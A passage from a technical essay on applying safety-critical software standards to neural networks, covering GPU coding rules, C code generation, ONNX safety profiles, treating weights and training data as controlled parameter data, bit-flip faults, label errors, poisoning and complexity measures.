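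Camara and colleagues audited 178 public code repositories for perception models, nearly all of those they could obtain from two leaderboards for 3D object detection. They used general Python checking tools, not MISRA. Only 13 repositories (7.3%) had no critical errors, which prevent the program from running or crash it, and no severe security problems. The low share is expected because researchers wrote this code to publish results, but companies often start from such code.

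One pattern, found in 69 repositories, is to catch an error and then do nothing about it, which would matter a great deal in a vehicle. In the example that Camara and colleagues give, if loading the weights fails, the program continues with whatever weights the network had before, and no other part of the system is notified that the detector is useless. A rule against ignoring errors would prevent this, and a tool can enforce it.

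### Pointers and memory on graphics processors

A GPU runs the same small function, called a kernel, in thousands of parallel threads. Programmers usually write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C and C++, or in OpenCL, which works on chips from several makers. Trompouki and Kosmidis (2018) argue in *Brook Auto* that every program in either language breaks ISO 26262's recommendations on pointers and dynamic memory, and therefore that neither language could be used at ASIL D.

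The conflict follows from how such a program works. While running, it allocates a block of GPU memory and receives a pointer to it. It copies the camera image into that block and starts the kernel, in which each thread uses its own number to select the pixel to process. The program then copies the result back. The programmer has to keep track of pointers into separate CPU and GPU memories and get the size of every copy right.

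Suppose the image has 100 by 100 pixels and the threads run in groups of 256. Covering all 10,000 pixels takes 40 groups, or 10,240 threads, so the last 240 threads have no pixel. Unless the programmer tells them to do nothing, they read or write memory beyond the end of the image. According to Trompouki and Kosmidis, such an error often crashes the GPU's driver and forces a restart of the whole system, so a fault in one task can stop the others.

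MISRA C restricts risky features of C, but a CUDA program without pointers could not reach its data. Trompouki and Kosmidis therefore chose Brook, an older GPU language from Stanford on which Nvidia based CUDA. A Brook kernel has no pointers or recursion. It receives its data as a stream, and each thread automatically gets its own element, which removes the problem of the 240 spare threads. Their subset, Brook Auto, also requires a fixed size for every stream and an upper limit for every loop, so a tool can calculate the maximum memory use in advance.

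The researchers tested the restricted language on existing programs for tasks such as sorting, image filtering and matrix multiplication, and had to make only trivial changes where a program broke the new rules. None of the programs was a neural network, but matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's computation. A weakness remains where a kernel uses an ordinary array index, because the hardware returns some value instead of raising an error if the index is out of range. The GPU keeps running, but the detector may process the wrong pixel unnoticed, whereas a crash could have triggered a safe stop.

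Other researchers keep CUDA and restrict how programs use memory. Rodriguez, Yarza and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of GPU Memory Allocation Characteristics*, extended a tool that records a program's memory requests during a first run. In later runs, the tool reserves a single pool of memory at start-up and serves every request from it. This suits a network with fixed layers, because each image leads to the same requests. A program whose requests depend on the image might later need more memory than the recorded run did. Of the 23 standard test programs the team tried, 13 produced errors or crashes that caused their embedded board to reboot, which shows that a fault in GPU code can affect the whole board.

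CUDA also offers a choice of memory models. In slides comparing them, Rodriguez (2026) rates ordinary allocation low for safety and "zero-copy" high. With zero-copy, the GPU reads the main processor's memory directly, so the programmer has no copies to manage. Rodriguez also describes a tool that rewrites code from one model to the other.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that the commercial checking tool Axivion could test GPU code written in CUDA against MISRA and Nvidia's own guidelines for CUDA C++. *On the MC/DC code coverage of Vulkan SC GPU code* (Martín Alemán, Agenjo and colleagues, 2022) explains how to apply MC/DC to programs for Vulkan SC, a GPU interface designed for safety-critical software.

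An assessor can therefore ask a supplier to follow a language subset and provide coverage figures for the kernels it writes itself. The chip maker's driver and libraries are harder to assess because the supplier may not have their source code. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the GPU's scheduler, which decides when each piece of work runs, as a black box. A coding rule for kernels does not set a firm limit on how long a kernel waits to run.

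### Generating restricted C from a trained model

For a small network, a developer can use a tool to generate plain C that runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes such a generator for aviation. The generator accepts already trained networks in which data flows only from input to output.

The network that compares two pressure sensors makes a convenient example. Its description, before generation, might look like this:

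```
input    x: 2 values
dense    weights [[1, -1], [-1, 1]], then max(0, ...)
dense    weights [[1, 1]]
output   y: 1 value
```

A "dense" layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. A generator could turn the description into the following C, simplified here:

```c
float inference(const float x[2])
{
    static const float w1[2][2] = {{1.0f, -1.0f}, {-1.0f, 1.0f}};
    static const float w2[2] = {1.0f, 1.0f};
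    float y = 0.0f;

    for (int i = 0; i < 2; ++i) {
        float sum = 0.0f;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; ++j) {
            sum += w1[i][j] * x[j];
        }
        y += w2[i] * ((sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f);
    }
    return y;
}
```

The program allocates no memory while running, and every loop has a fixed limit. It performs six multiplications whatever the sensors read. A reviewer can check the code in a minute or two. The code for a much larger dense layer would differ mainly in the size of the arrays and the loop limits. If training had set the last number in *w*₁ to 0.1, the fault described earlier, the code would still comply with the subset.

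Fixed loops also let an engineer calculate the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on a given processor. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) does this for an image network modelled on GoogLeNet. The timing tool's bounds for each layer added up to 29 billion processor cycles. At a billion cycles a second, one image would take 29 seconds, far too slow for a vehicle.

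The real figure would probably be much lower. The timing tool did not support the processor used in the trial, so the team calculated the bounds for a simpler chip. For the middle part of the network, the bound was 4.81 billion cycles, whereas the trial processor took 272 million. These figures come from different hardware, though, and a certification authority would want a bound for the processor used in flight.

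Aït-Aïssa and colleagues spread the work over four processor cores. This reduced the calculated bound on total execution time by only 8%, because two early layers accounted for more than four-fifths of the total and neither could be split between cores. In the middle part of the network, which has parallel branches, the bound fell by 46% and the measured time by 31%.

Parallel code is also more complex than the single-core version, and so harder to analyse. When one core needs another's result, it waits in a loop until the other core changes a flag. The loop does not limit the wait, so the timing bound depends on the other core finishing on schedule. The team adds a margin for shared-memory delays but does not study them precisely. An assessor would have to examine both the schedule and the margin, because checking the C code against MISRA would not cover them.

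*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents another generator like ACETONE, which converts networks from Keras, a popular training library, into C with predictable timing. These tools show that inference code can follow strict language rules when the network is modest and the developer accepts slower execution. Developers of large detectors that depend on a GPU have to rely on the less settled practices for CUDA.

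### Training tools and conversion tools

A faulty compiler can introduce a mistake into a program even when every reviewer has approved the source code. Standards therefore require developers to consider their tools as well as the product. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, follows ISO 26262 in separating tool classification from tool qualification. To classify a tool, the developer assesses whether a malfunction could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely other steps in the process are to detect this. If a fault could easily go undetected, the developer must qualify the tool, for instance by testing it systematically or showing that its makers followed a suitable process.

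Training programs do fairly well under this test. Suppose a bug makes the program count some images ten times. The weights will differ from those a correct program would have produced, but nobody specified the weights in advance. The developer tests the model on independent images. If the bug has made the model worse at detecting pedestrians, the tests have a good chance of showing it. If the model still meets its requirements, the bug may not matter.

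A conversion tool often runs after those tests. It may turn 32-bit weights into small whole numbers, merge layers or rearrange arrays for a particular chip. If the conversion introduces an error, the vehicle runs a model that nobody has tested. Rounding is easy to get wrong. Python's *round* function turns 2.5 into 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while C's *round* turns 2.5 into 3. A programmer who rewrites a Python routine in C line by line may therefore change thousands of values slightly.

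Engineers can check a converted model by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing their outputs. *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026) describes a compiler for an open-source accelerator chip, along with a simulator for this check. The simulator runs the compiled model and compares its results with those of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running models, or with a simple reference version in Python. Compiled models have not yet been evaluated on the real chip.

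Comparison catches mistakes that affect most images but often misses rare ones. The overflow described earlier, in which a running total becomes too large for its variable, happens only with unusual image patches. If it affects one image in 100,000, a comparison of 10,000 images will miss it about 90% of the time, yet a camera in constant use could produce several such images a day. A coding rule that makes a checking tool flag the undersized variable is far more reliable here than adding test images.

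Developers can also choose a converter whose work they can inspect. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a detector trained in Keras and deployed with Darknet, a framework that produces C or CUDA code. The paper notes that Darknet's source code is open, so an assessor could analyse whether it preserves the model's meaning. The faults in YOLO's code, which is also open, suggest that openness helps only if somebody does the analysis. ACETONE's output is easier to inspect because it is short and follows the model's layers in order. ACETONE handles each layer as a Python object, but a reviewer who has checked the generated C code doesn't need to trust the generator.

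The case for treating training tools leniently also has limits. It relies on the program that scores the tests, which would let a bad model pass if it counted a missed pedestrian as a success. That program therefore deserves closer scrutiny than the training program. Tests also failed to detect the backdoor in the digit network, and a malicious or badly faulty training program could leave a similar defect. Under the stricter view in EN 50716's annex, the training algorithm's software would also have to follow the railway standard.

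Requiring a language subset for training tools would be expensive, because most of them use Python. In Python, the same name can refer to a number at one point and text at another, so a checking tool often cannot determine in advance what an operation will do. Programmers can add notes about the intended types, but Python doesn't enforce them when the program runs. Bloomfield and colleagues found hardly any methods for analysing Python beyond simple style and error checkers. For software that goes into the vehicle, they recommended that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical Python in a language they can verify. For a training program that stays in the laboratory, the developer would probably improve safety more by spending the money on independent tests and on checking the scoring program.

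### A safety profile for ONNX

Between training and conversion, many developers store the model in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format. An ONNX file lists the model's operations, called operators, the connections between them, and the weights. Both ACETONE and the compiler for the accelerator chip can read it. If two tools interpret the same file differently, the developer may install a different function from the one tested.

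ONNX was not designed to ensure that every program running a model gets the same result. In a talk introducing the format, Fehlner (2022) listed a full specification of the operators among its features, but placed the way software executes the model outside its scope. This lets chip makers rearrange the calculations to suit their hardware. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the order of a calculation can change the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the nearest storable values are eight apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1.

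Unusual inputs can cause larger differences. Suppose one of the pressure sensors fails and its driver supplies NaN ("not a number"). In the C example above, *sum* becomes NaN, the comparison with zero is false, and the program outputs 0. The software then reports that the sensors agree, even though one is broken. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, returns NaN for the same operation, which a later check could detect. Both programs compute "max(0, *x*)" correctly for every ordinary number, so tests with valid readings would show no difference between them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a robot in which a NaN error could have caused uncontrolled acceleration.

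According to the ONNX project's security documentation, a file can pass the format's own validation and still contain operations that do not follow the specification. Loading a file does not run the full check, which a developer has to request.

A working group called SONNX is trying to define a safety-related profile of the ONNX format. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE conference on electronic design, Jenn (2026) explained that syntax and semantics must be precise and unambiguous when a tool interprets a model or translates it into a lower-level form. The group wants to meet industrial and safety requirements without departing from the ONNX standard, so developers can presumably keep using their existing tools. At the time of the talk, the group had initial results but no finished profile that a contract could cite.

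A language subset such as MISRA C can forbid an unclear feature. The SONNX group can also leave out awkward operators, such as ones that repeat a calculation until the data meets some condition, which makes timing hard to predict. But any useful profile must include multiplication, addition and max(0, *x*), so the group has to supply the missing definitions for these operators, including what happens with NaN and with numbers too large to store.

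A restricted language must also specify how exact the results must be. A fixed order of addition would give identical answers everywhere, but it would slow down GPUs, which gain much of their speed by adding numbers in parallel. A permitted margin of error would avoid this slowdown, but two programs within the margin could still act differently. If a car brakes whenever the detector's score reaches 0.5, one program may calculate 0.500001 and brake while another calculates 0.499999 and does not. The developer would then have to show that such a small difference never determines whether the car stops, perhaps by requiring the same result from several images.

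ISO 26262's criteria for choosing a design, modelling or programming language can be used to judge an ONNX profile. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis*, a draft assessment of the programming language Rust, reproduces these criteria. The first is "an unambiguous and comprehensible definition", and others concern modularity and structured constructs. A well-written ONNX profile could meet all of these. An assessor could then check a converter against a definite meaning for each operator, which would make the converter much easier to qualify.

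However, the criteria apply to the language, not to the function written in it. Every tool that followed the profile would reproduce a faulty weight exactly, and the weights would be no easier to read.

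## Whether weights and training data fall under data-protection rules

Defining every operator precisely does not help if the stored weights are wrong. Engineers have to classify the weights before they can apply rules to them, because a weight file is stored as data but determines the system's behaviour as code does.

Conventional systems have files like this too, and losing one can be fatal. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville a few minutes into a test flight, killing four of the six crew. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported that investigators were examining whether somebody had accidentally wiped the "torque calibration parameters" for three engines while installing the engine software. Each engine's computer needs its own set of these numbers to work. The engine software had no known bugs, according to Fortune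 (2015). These were early reports, but inspecting the code would not have revealed such a fault.

### What the standards require of stored parameters

DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item. The developer keeps it under separate version control, and it has the same DAL as the software that uses it.

The developer may verify the file separately from the program only if tests show that the program works correctly with every file that has the permitted structure and safely handles files that don't. The developer must also be able to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. An airline can then change a configuration table without paying to verify the whole program again. Makers of neural networks would like to do the same after retraining, but they can't verify all the behaviour that a large network's weights produce, so they would have to verify the weights and the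 program together.

Verification of the file itself has to show that it contains nothing the requirements don't define, that every element has the correct value and is consistent with the others, and that the checks covered every element. Coverage is easy to show for a typical image network, which uses nearly all its weights on every image, but it is difficult to show that each weight has the correct value.

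Annex C of ISO 26262's software part distinguishes two kinds of stored parameters. Configuration data controls how the developer builds the program, for example by including or leaving out a feature. Calibration data, such as an engine's idling speed, goes in after the build. A separate file of weights resembles calibration data. The developer has to specify the valid values, purpose, range and units of calibration data, and how the values depend on one another. The annex lists plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes as ways to detect unintended changes.

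A pump's pressure limit satisfies these requirements easily, but a single weight satisfies only some of them:

| What the developer must establish | Pressure limit of 16 bar | One weight among millions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stops the pump before a pipe bursts | Nobody can usually state one |
| Valid range | Follows from the strength of the pipe | Follows only from the spread of the trained weights |
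| Correct value | An engineer can calculate it | Whatever value training produced |
| No change since approval | An error-detecting code | An error-detecting code |

How the weights are packaged also affects which rules apply. A code generator such as ACETONE can write them into the C program as constants, which makes them part of the executable instead of a parameter file. If the rules for parameter files were stricter, a developer could avoid them by changing a setting in the generator.

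### Whether a weight can have a correct value

The argument for treating weights as parameter data is that they fit the definition and would then be subject to rules requiring version control, an integrity level and protection against corruption. Treating them this way would also stop a developer from exempting the most influential numbers in the system by calling them part of the design. Britain's JSP 936 similarly includes data in its definition of software. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, cite an earlier paper in which Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, argued that a model's parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them.

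The objection is that nobody can state the correct value of any single weight, partly because a network has so many. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469, even a network that engineers have shrunk has too many parameters for anyone to understand what each contributes to a requirement.

But the problem also arises in a network small enough to work through by hand. In the network that compares two pressure sensors, one neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and passes the result to the output with a weight of 1. Suppose training had doubled both weights going into the neuron and halved the one coming out. The neuron's contribution would be

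½ × max(0, 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂) = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),

which is the same for every pair of readings. A first weight of 1 and a first weight of 2 are therefore both correct, depending on the other weights. A reviewer who knew the requirement perfectly still couldn't say which number should be in the file.

Weights can be judged correct only as a whole set. A developer could reasonably treat the weights file as one large data element, whose value is correct if the network meets its requirements. But the only evidence that the value is correct would then come from testing the network.

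The objection therefore invalidates only the rule about correct values. An assessor can still ask whether the weights in the vehicle are the ones the testers approved, and a developer can answer almost completely.

### Detecting a changed weight

An error-detecting code works on weights as it does on any other data, because the check doesn't depend on what the data is for. Suppose a file contains four weights, stored as the bytes 64, 12, 200 and 31. They add up to 307, and a simple checksum is the remainder after dividing by 256, which is 51. The developer stores this checksum with the file. If a memory fault changes 64 to 192, the sum becomes 435 and the remainder 179. The program compares 179 with 51 and rejects the file.

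A simple sum misses errors that cancel out. If a second fault changes 200 to 72, the total returns to 307 and the check passes. Developers therefore prefer a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which depends on the position of each bit as well as its value. A standard 32-bit CRC detects any single-bit error and misses about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions.

Even those odds depend on how often corruption occurs. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) describes a data link on which a faulty transmitter sent continuous random noise. The receivers used parity checks and a CRC, but the designers had expected only occasional errors. Under constant noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, which could have been lethal. A system that keeps finding errors in its weights should therefore stop relying on that memory, not just reload the file.

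A CRC also does not protect against someone who changes the weights and recalculates the CRC. The developer needs a digital signature to detect this, because an attacker cannot produce a valid one without the secret key.

The timing of the check also matters. Many programs check a file only when they load it, and then run for hours. Even if a program rechecks a 100-megabyte network every ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h could cover almost 140 metres with a corrupted detector. Memory with built-in error correction avoids most of this delay because it checks the data each time the processor reads it. However, it cannot detect that somebody loaded the wrong file, so a developer needs both kinds of check.

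### One flipped bit in 0.5

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent *e* and 23 for a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127).

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11111110, which is 254. The number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do much less:

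| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign | −0.5 |

Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, and the top exponent bit of these weights is 0. If corruption sets that bit to 1, almost any of them becomes enormous. The corrupted weight then overwhelms every other input to its neuron, and the neuron's output may overwhelm the rest of the network.

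Storing weights as small whole numbers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. If an eight-bit format represents 0.5 as 64, flipping the top bit gives −64, or −0.5. That change of 128 steps may still matter, but it is the largest a single flip can cause.

A plausibility check can catch the worst case of corruption in 32-bit weights. If no trained weight is larger than 3, the program can reject any weight above 3. This check would catch a weight corrupted to 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not one corrupted to −0.5. Plausibility checking is one of the few rules for calibration data that developers can apply to individual weights without knowing what each weight is for.

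### Experiments with memory faults

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped individual bits in 19 image-classification models across six network designs and three tasks. Most had at least one weight where flipping one bit destroyed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. The researchers estimated that 40% to 50% of the weights in a model could each cause a drop of more than 10%. The harmful flips were mainly in the exponent, and positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones. This fits the arithmetic, because a huge negative input only switches off a neuron that computes max(0, *x*).

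The researchers also tested a real weakness of memory chips, in which heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker sharing the same computer could reduce accuracy by up to 99% with a single bit flip, even without knowledge of the model. Storing weights at low precision and using neurons whose output has an upper limit made the models more resistant.

Low precision does not protect against an attacker who can choose several bits to flip. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan reduced the accuracy of an eight-bit ResNet-18, a common image network, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced it by less than one percentage point.

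Researchers had mostly studied this kind of disturbance in the main memory of ordinary computers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended the work to graphics processors in *GPUHammer*. They produced eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, and a single flip reduced an image network's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The A6000's optional error-correcting memory would have repaired these flips, which were all isolated. Turning it on slowed inference by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. That overhead seems small for a safety function, but a supplier with a tight time limit for each image has to plan for the slowdown.

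These results and the finding reported in TR 5469 can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 states that researchers have shown that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, which are temporary faults such as a bit flipping when a particle strikes a memory cell. A random flip rarely hits the worst bit. If 45% of the weights each have one dangerous bit out of 32, about one random flip in 70 causes serious damage.

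One in 70 may still be too many for safety. If 10,000 vehicles each had one bit flip in their weights every year, about 140 vehicles each year would run a badly degraded detector until they reloaded the file. TR 5469 suggests injecting faults into individual weights to find the vulnerable parts of a network, and training the network with simulated hardware errors so that it tolerates them. Both are useful where memory protection is incomplete. However, a network trained to tolerate one type of error may not tolerate another, while error-correcting memory works the same way whatever the network has learned.

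The old data-protection rules work about as well for weights in use as for any other data, and they guard against a failure that can be much worse than a wrong digit in a settings file.

### Errors in labels

Errors can also enter the data before training produces any weights. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists incorrect labels among the main causes of learning errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that even in ten widely used test sets, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

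Wrong labels in the test set distort the evidence for safety. If 3% of the images marked as containing a person contain nobody, a perfect detector will appear to miss 3% of people. A developer therefore cannot use that test set to demonstrate a miss rate below 1%.

Errors that annotators make consistently are more dangerous. Suppose annotators overlook people half-hidden behind parked cars in both the training and the test images. The detector learns to ignore such people, and its misses count as correct in the test. Adding more test images labelled the same way would make the developer more confident without revealing the error.

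Correcting the labels can have side effects. In ordinary software, engineers try to design safety measures that don't interfere with each other. TR 5469 warns that trained models lack this separation, so data added to reduce one risk may alter how the model handles another. So after fixing the labels for partly hidden people, the developer has to repeat the tests for everyone else.

### Leakage between training and test data

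A test is a fair measure of a model only if the training data doesn't contain the test examples or close copies of them. A camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. If a developer splits these at random, many test images will have close copies in the training set. Suppose 30% of the test images do, and the detector misses nobody in them. If it misses 2% of people in the other images, the measured miss rate will be 1.4%.

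Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality or certification team keep the final test set, so that the developers never see it. They also propose recording a hash of every item, a kind of fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The hashes cover the labels and other descriptions as well as the images, which is sensible because somebody could relabel a pedestrian as background without changing the image.

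Hashes make it easy to prove that the two sets have no identical files, but they are useless for finding near-copies. A hash is good at detecting corruption because the smallest difference in a pixel changes it completely. For the same reason, two successive images from the same camera have unrelated hashes. A better precaution is to put all the images from one journey in the same set.

Training and validation data may be too similar even when they come from separate journeys. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns against using the same sources, environments, simulators or tools for both. If one simulator generates both sets and makes every shadow too sharp, validation will not show how well the detector handles real shadows, even if the sets share no files.

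### Poisoned data

Somebody may also alter training data deliberately. Changing only 1% of the training images was enough to create the backdoor in the digit network.

This bears on a disagreement about how carefully developers need to control training data. The earlier Xwing paper proposed treating it like aeronautical design data. Durand and colleagues, two of whom also worked at Xwing, argue that for certification a developer needs to trace only the finished model and the test set used to certify it. They consider it good practice to keep similar records of the training data, but say this may not be critical because the authority judges the model by its performance.

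That argument works for accidental mistakes that the test set can expose, but not for a backdoor, which an attacker designs so that ordinary tests will not trigger it. An investigator who suspects a backdoor needs to know where the training images came from and who could change them. The earlier paper's position is stronger for a safety function.

A checksum detects only changes made after the developer calculates it. If an attacker alters the images before then, the poisoned version will pass the check. The developer therefore has to examine the data's source and collection method, and restrict access from the start. Renting computers from another company for training adds to the risk because more people can reach the data.

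### What the guidance on data asks for

Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469 covers both weights and training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text calls for configuration control throughout the model's life, including records of the data's origin, access permissions and quality. For this, it refers to a process similar to the one in Annex C of ISO 26262's software part. The IET likewise recommends extending configuration control to data, AI development and third-party code.

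The clause suggests countering poisoning by removing neurons that normal data rarely activates, then briefly retraining the network on data the developer has protected locally. This could remove some hidden behaviour, but it also changes the weights, so the developer has to test the network again. The clause does not set integrity levels, or specify which error-detecting code to use or how much data is enough. Its reference to Annex C also brings in a requirement to state a purpose and valid range for each value, which developers can hardly meet for weights. The word "similar" presumably lets them omit this requirement.

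DO-200B, the aviation standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, has more specific requirements. Users define the quality they need, including accuracy, resolution, completeness, timeliness and traceability to the origin. Each organisation in the supply chain must preserve that quality as it receives, converts and passes on the data. Durand and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the standard to ML data. Much of it would transfer well, since images also pass between many parties on the way from the camera to the training computer.

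An accident at Kathmandu in March 2015, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club lists among data-related incidents, shows why preserving data accurately is not enough. A Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 landed partly off the runway and was damaged beyond repair. Its navigation database contained the planned position of a runway threshold that the authorities never moved, and the published coordinates were also too far to the left. A checksum on the database could have matched despite these errors, because it checks only whether data has changed.

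Surveyors can find an error in runway data by measuring the runway again, whereas no measurement can establish the correct mixture of images for a pedestrian detector. DO-200B could ensure that every image reaches the training computer intact and with its history attached, but the developer would still have to decide which images to collect.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance comes closest to addressing that choice. According to the club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, the guidance began with the view that existing standards and practices did not deal adequately with data. According to the 2025 edition, the line between data and software is blurred. For instance, the person sending a file to a 3D printer treats it as data, but the printer runs it as a program. The guidance therefore focuses on which properties of the data must hold for the system to be safe.

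The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), the current edition, lists 24 such properties. Integrity means that data is "correct, true and unaltered", but a checksum can establish only that it is unaltered. Fidelity, a separate property, is how well the data matches the real world. A developer claiming conformance must provide evidence of having analysed, among other things, the effects of missing and malicious data.

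The developer also assigns each item a data safety assurance level from 1 to 4, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely an error is to cause it. Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2025 method, the likelihood is lower if people can easily prevent, detect or correct the error. In the depot truck, corrupted weights could kill somebody, but a working check and a spare copy make that unlikely. A training set without images of kneeling people could also kill somebody, and no routine check would reveal the omission. The training set therefore deserves more attention than the weight file, even though the weight file is what runs in the truck.

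The method is less helpful for ML training data. The 2025 edition recommends checksums and hashes at level 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4, but these recommendations are for data that the system processes in operation. Its detailed tables of techniques cover five categories of data, which do not include ML training data. According to the guidance, few standards exist for such data, developers find it difficult to quantify how much is enough, and engineers have no agreed test for when the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

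Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, so a developer may add simulated ones to the training data to make sure the model learns them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that this can make the model worse in ordinary conditions. For example, if a developer triples the number of images of people lying in the road, the truck may brake for shadows.

Safety guidance from the University of York requires training data to cover all the operating scenarios in the system's defined environment. To check this, somebody has to list the scenarios and compare the data with the list. If a detector must recognize people in a depot at night but its training set has no images of people in the dark, a hash check on the set will still pass as long as the data hasn't changed.

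## Whether complexity limits can be applied to a neural network

A complexity limit for a neural network needs a measure and a maximum value. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests counting nodes, connections or layers but sets no maximum. To set one, engineers need a measure that rises as a network becomes harder to check or more likely to be wrong, as the usual complexity measure is supposed to do for ordinary code.

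### Independent paths

In the 1970s many companies limited the length of a module, for example to 50 lines at IBM. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines can hold 25 "if" statements in a row, which create 33.5 million possible paths through the code, and nobody would test more than a few of them.

He proposed cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths. To calculate it, draw the program as a graph in which *n* nodes represent blocks of code and *e* edges represent the possible moves between them. The complexity is

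*v* = *e* − *n* + 2,

which is the smallest number of paths that can be combined to produce all the others. For well-structured code, it equals the number of decisions plus one, so programmers can skip the graph. McCabe preferred to count each condition separately, which gives the pump controller's *(A and B) or C* a score of 4. His 25 "if" statements score 26.

McCabe's project teams used a complexity limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". He had little evidence for it. He measured 24 routines from a graphics system, several of which scored above 40, and found that their ranking by complexity closely matched the project team's ranking by reliability. But the team had picked those routines because they were troublesome.

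The case was stronger by 1996, when the US standards institute NIST published *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996), a guide to the method. It cites numerous studies in which complex modules contained more errors, with a sharp rise above a certain complexity score. The method also uses the score as the number of tests a module needs. The guide accepts limits of up to 15 for experienced teams and lets developers exceed the limit if they explain why in writing.

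### A dense layer scores 4

The C program for the two pressure sensors computes a dense layer with an outer loop over the neurons, an inner loop over the inputs and one activation test. These three decisions give the program a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

The layer has 100 weights if it has ten inputs and ten neurons, and ten million if it has 1,000 neurons and takes the 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale image as inputs. The code for the two versions differs only in its stored weights, array sizes and loop limits, so both score 4, the same as the pump's stop rule.

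The loop hides the kind of complexity that worried McCabe. Given enough inputs, 25 neurons can form 33.5 million combinations of active and inactive, as many as the paths through his 25 "if" statements. If a code generator writes a separate branch for each neuron, the score is 26 for 25 neurons and 1,001 for 1,000. A limit of 10 would therefore encourage the developer to use the loop, which makes the inference code easier to read but doesn't change the function the network computes.

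Watson and McCabe warn about a scoring method with a similar weakness. One developer divided each module's complexity score by its number of "switch" branches, so adding a ten-branch statement that did nothing could cut a score from 90 to 10. A neural network's score stays low without any such addition.

A score of 4 is fair for the inference code but doesn't account for the weights. McCabe allowed an exemption for a long list of separate cases, which Watson and McCabe justify because a programmer can understand and maintain each case in isolation. A developer might seek a similar exemption for the network, but nobody can understand and maintain a neuron in isolation when its output feeds every neuron in the next layer.

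### Counting weights, connections and layers

The number of weights in a network is a good predictor of how much memory it needs and, in most designs, a rough guide to its running time. It can mislead about running time when a filter slides over an image, because the filter reuses the same few weights at every position. On a 100 by 100 image, a 3 by 3 filter has nine weights but makes 86,436 connections, so whether it meets a complexity limit could depend on which of the two the limit counts.

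The number of layers is an even poorer guide to a network's size. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports experiments on a network with a single hidden layer and more than a billion weights.

Developers can often reduce these counts by pruning, which removes the weights and neurons that contribute least to the output. *AFE 87* (2020), a report by the aerospace research consortium AVSI, says that developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on performance. It compares pruning to removing dead code, which reduces the chance of an unintended function. The project's members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA.

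Pruning a neural network is only partly like removing dead code, because it can remove wanted functions as well as unwanted ones. Removing dead code changes nothing because the code never runs, but a pruned weight did contribute something, perhaps on rare images. If one test image in 1,000 shows a person in a wheelchair and the pruned network misses all of them, those misses lower its overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

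### The complexity of the task

The complexity analysis in AFE 87 measures the complexity of the task and of training, not of the network itself. For a game, it considers the size of the search space, which depends on the number of available moves and the length of the game. AFE 87 gives this size as 10¹²³ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. A car's steering angle and speed are continuous, so engineers would first have to divide them into steps, and the size of the search space would depend on the size of those steps.

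For driving, the report therefore suggests looking at the amount of sensor data or computing power. It estimates that a self-driving car generates about four terabytes of data in an hour and a half. Training a modern system can take more than 10¹⁸ operations a second for a day, although the finished network may need far less computing power.

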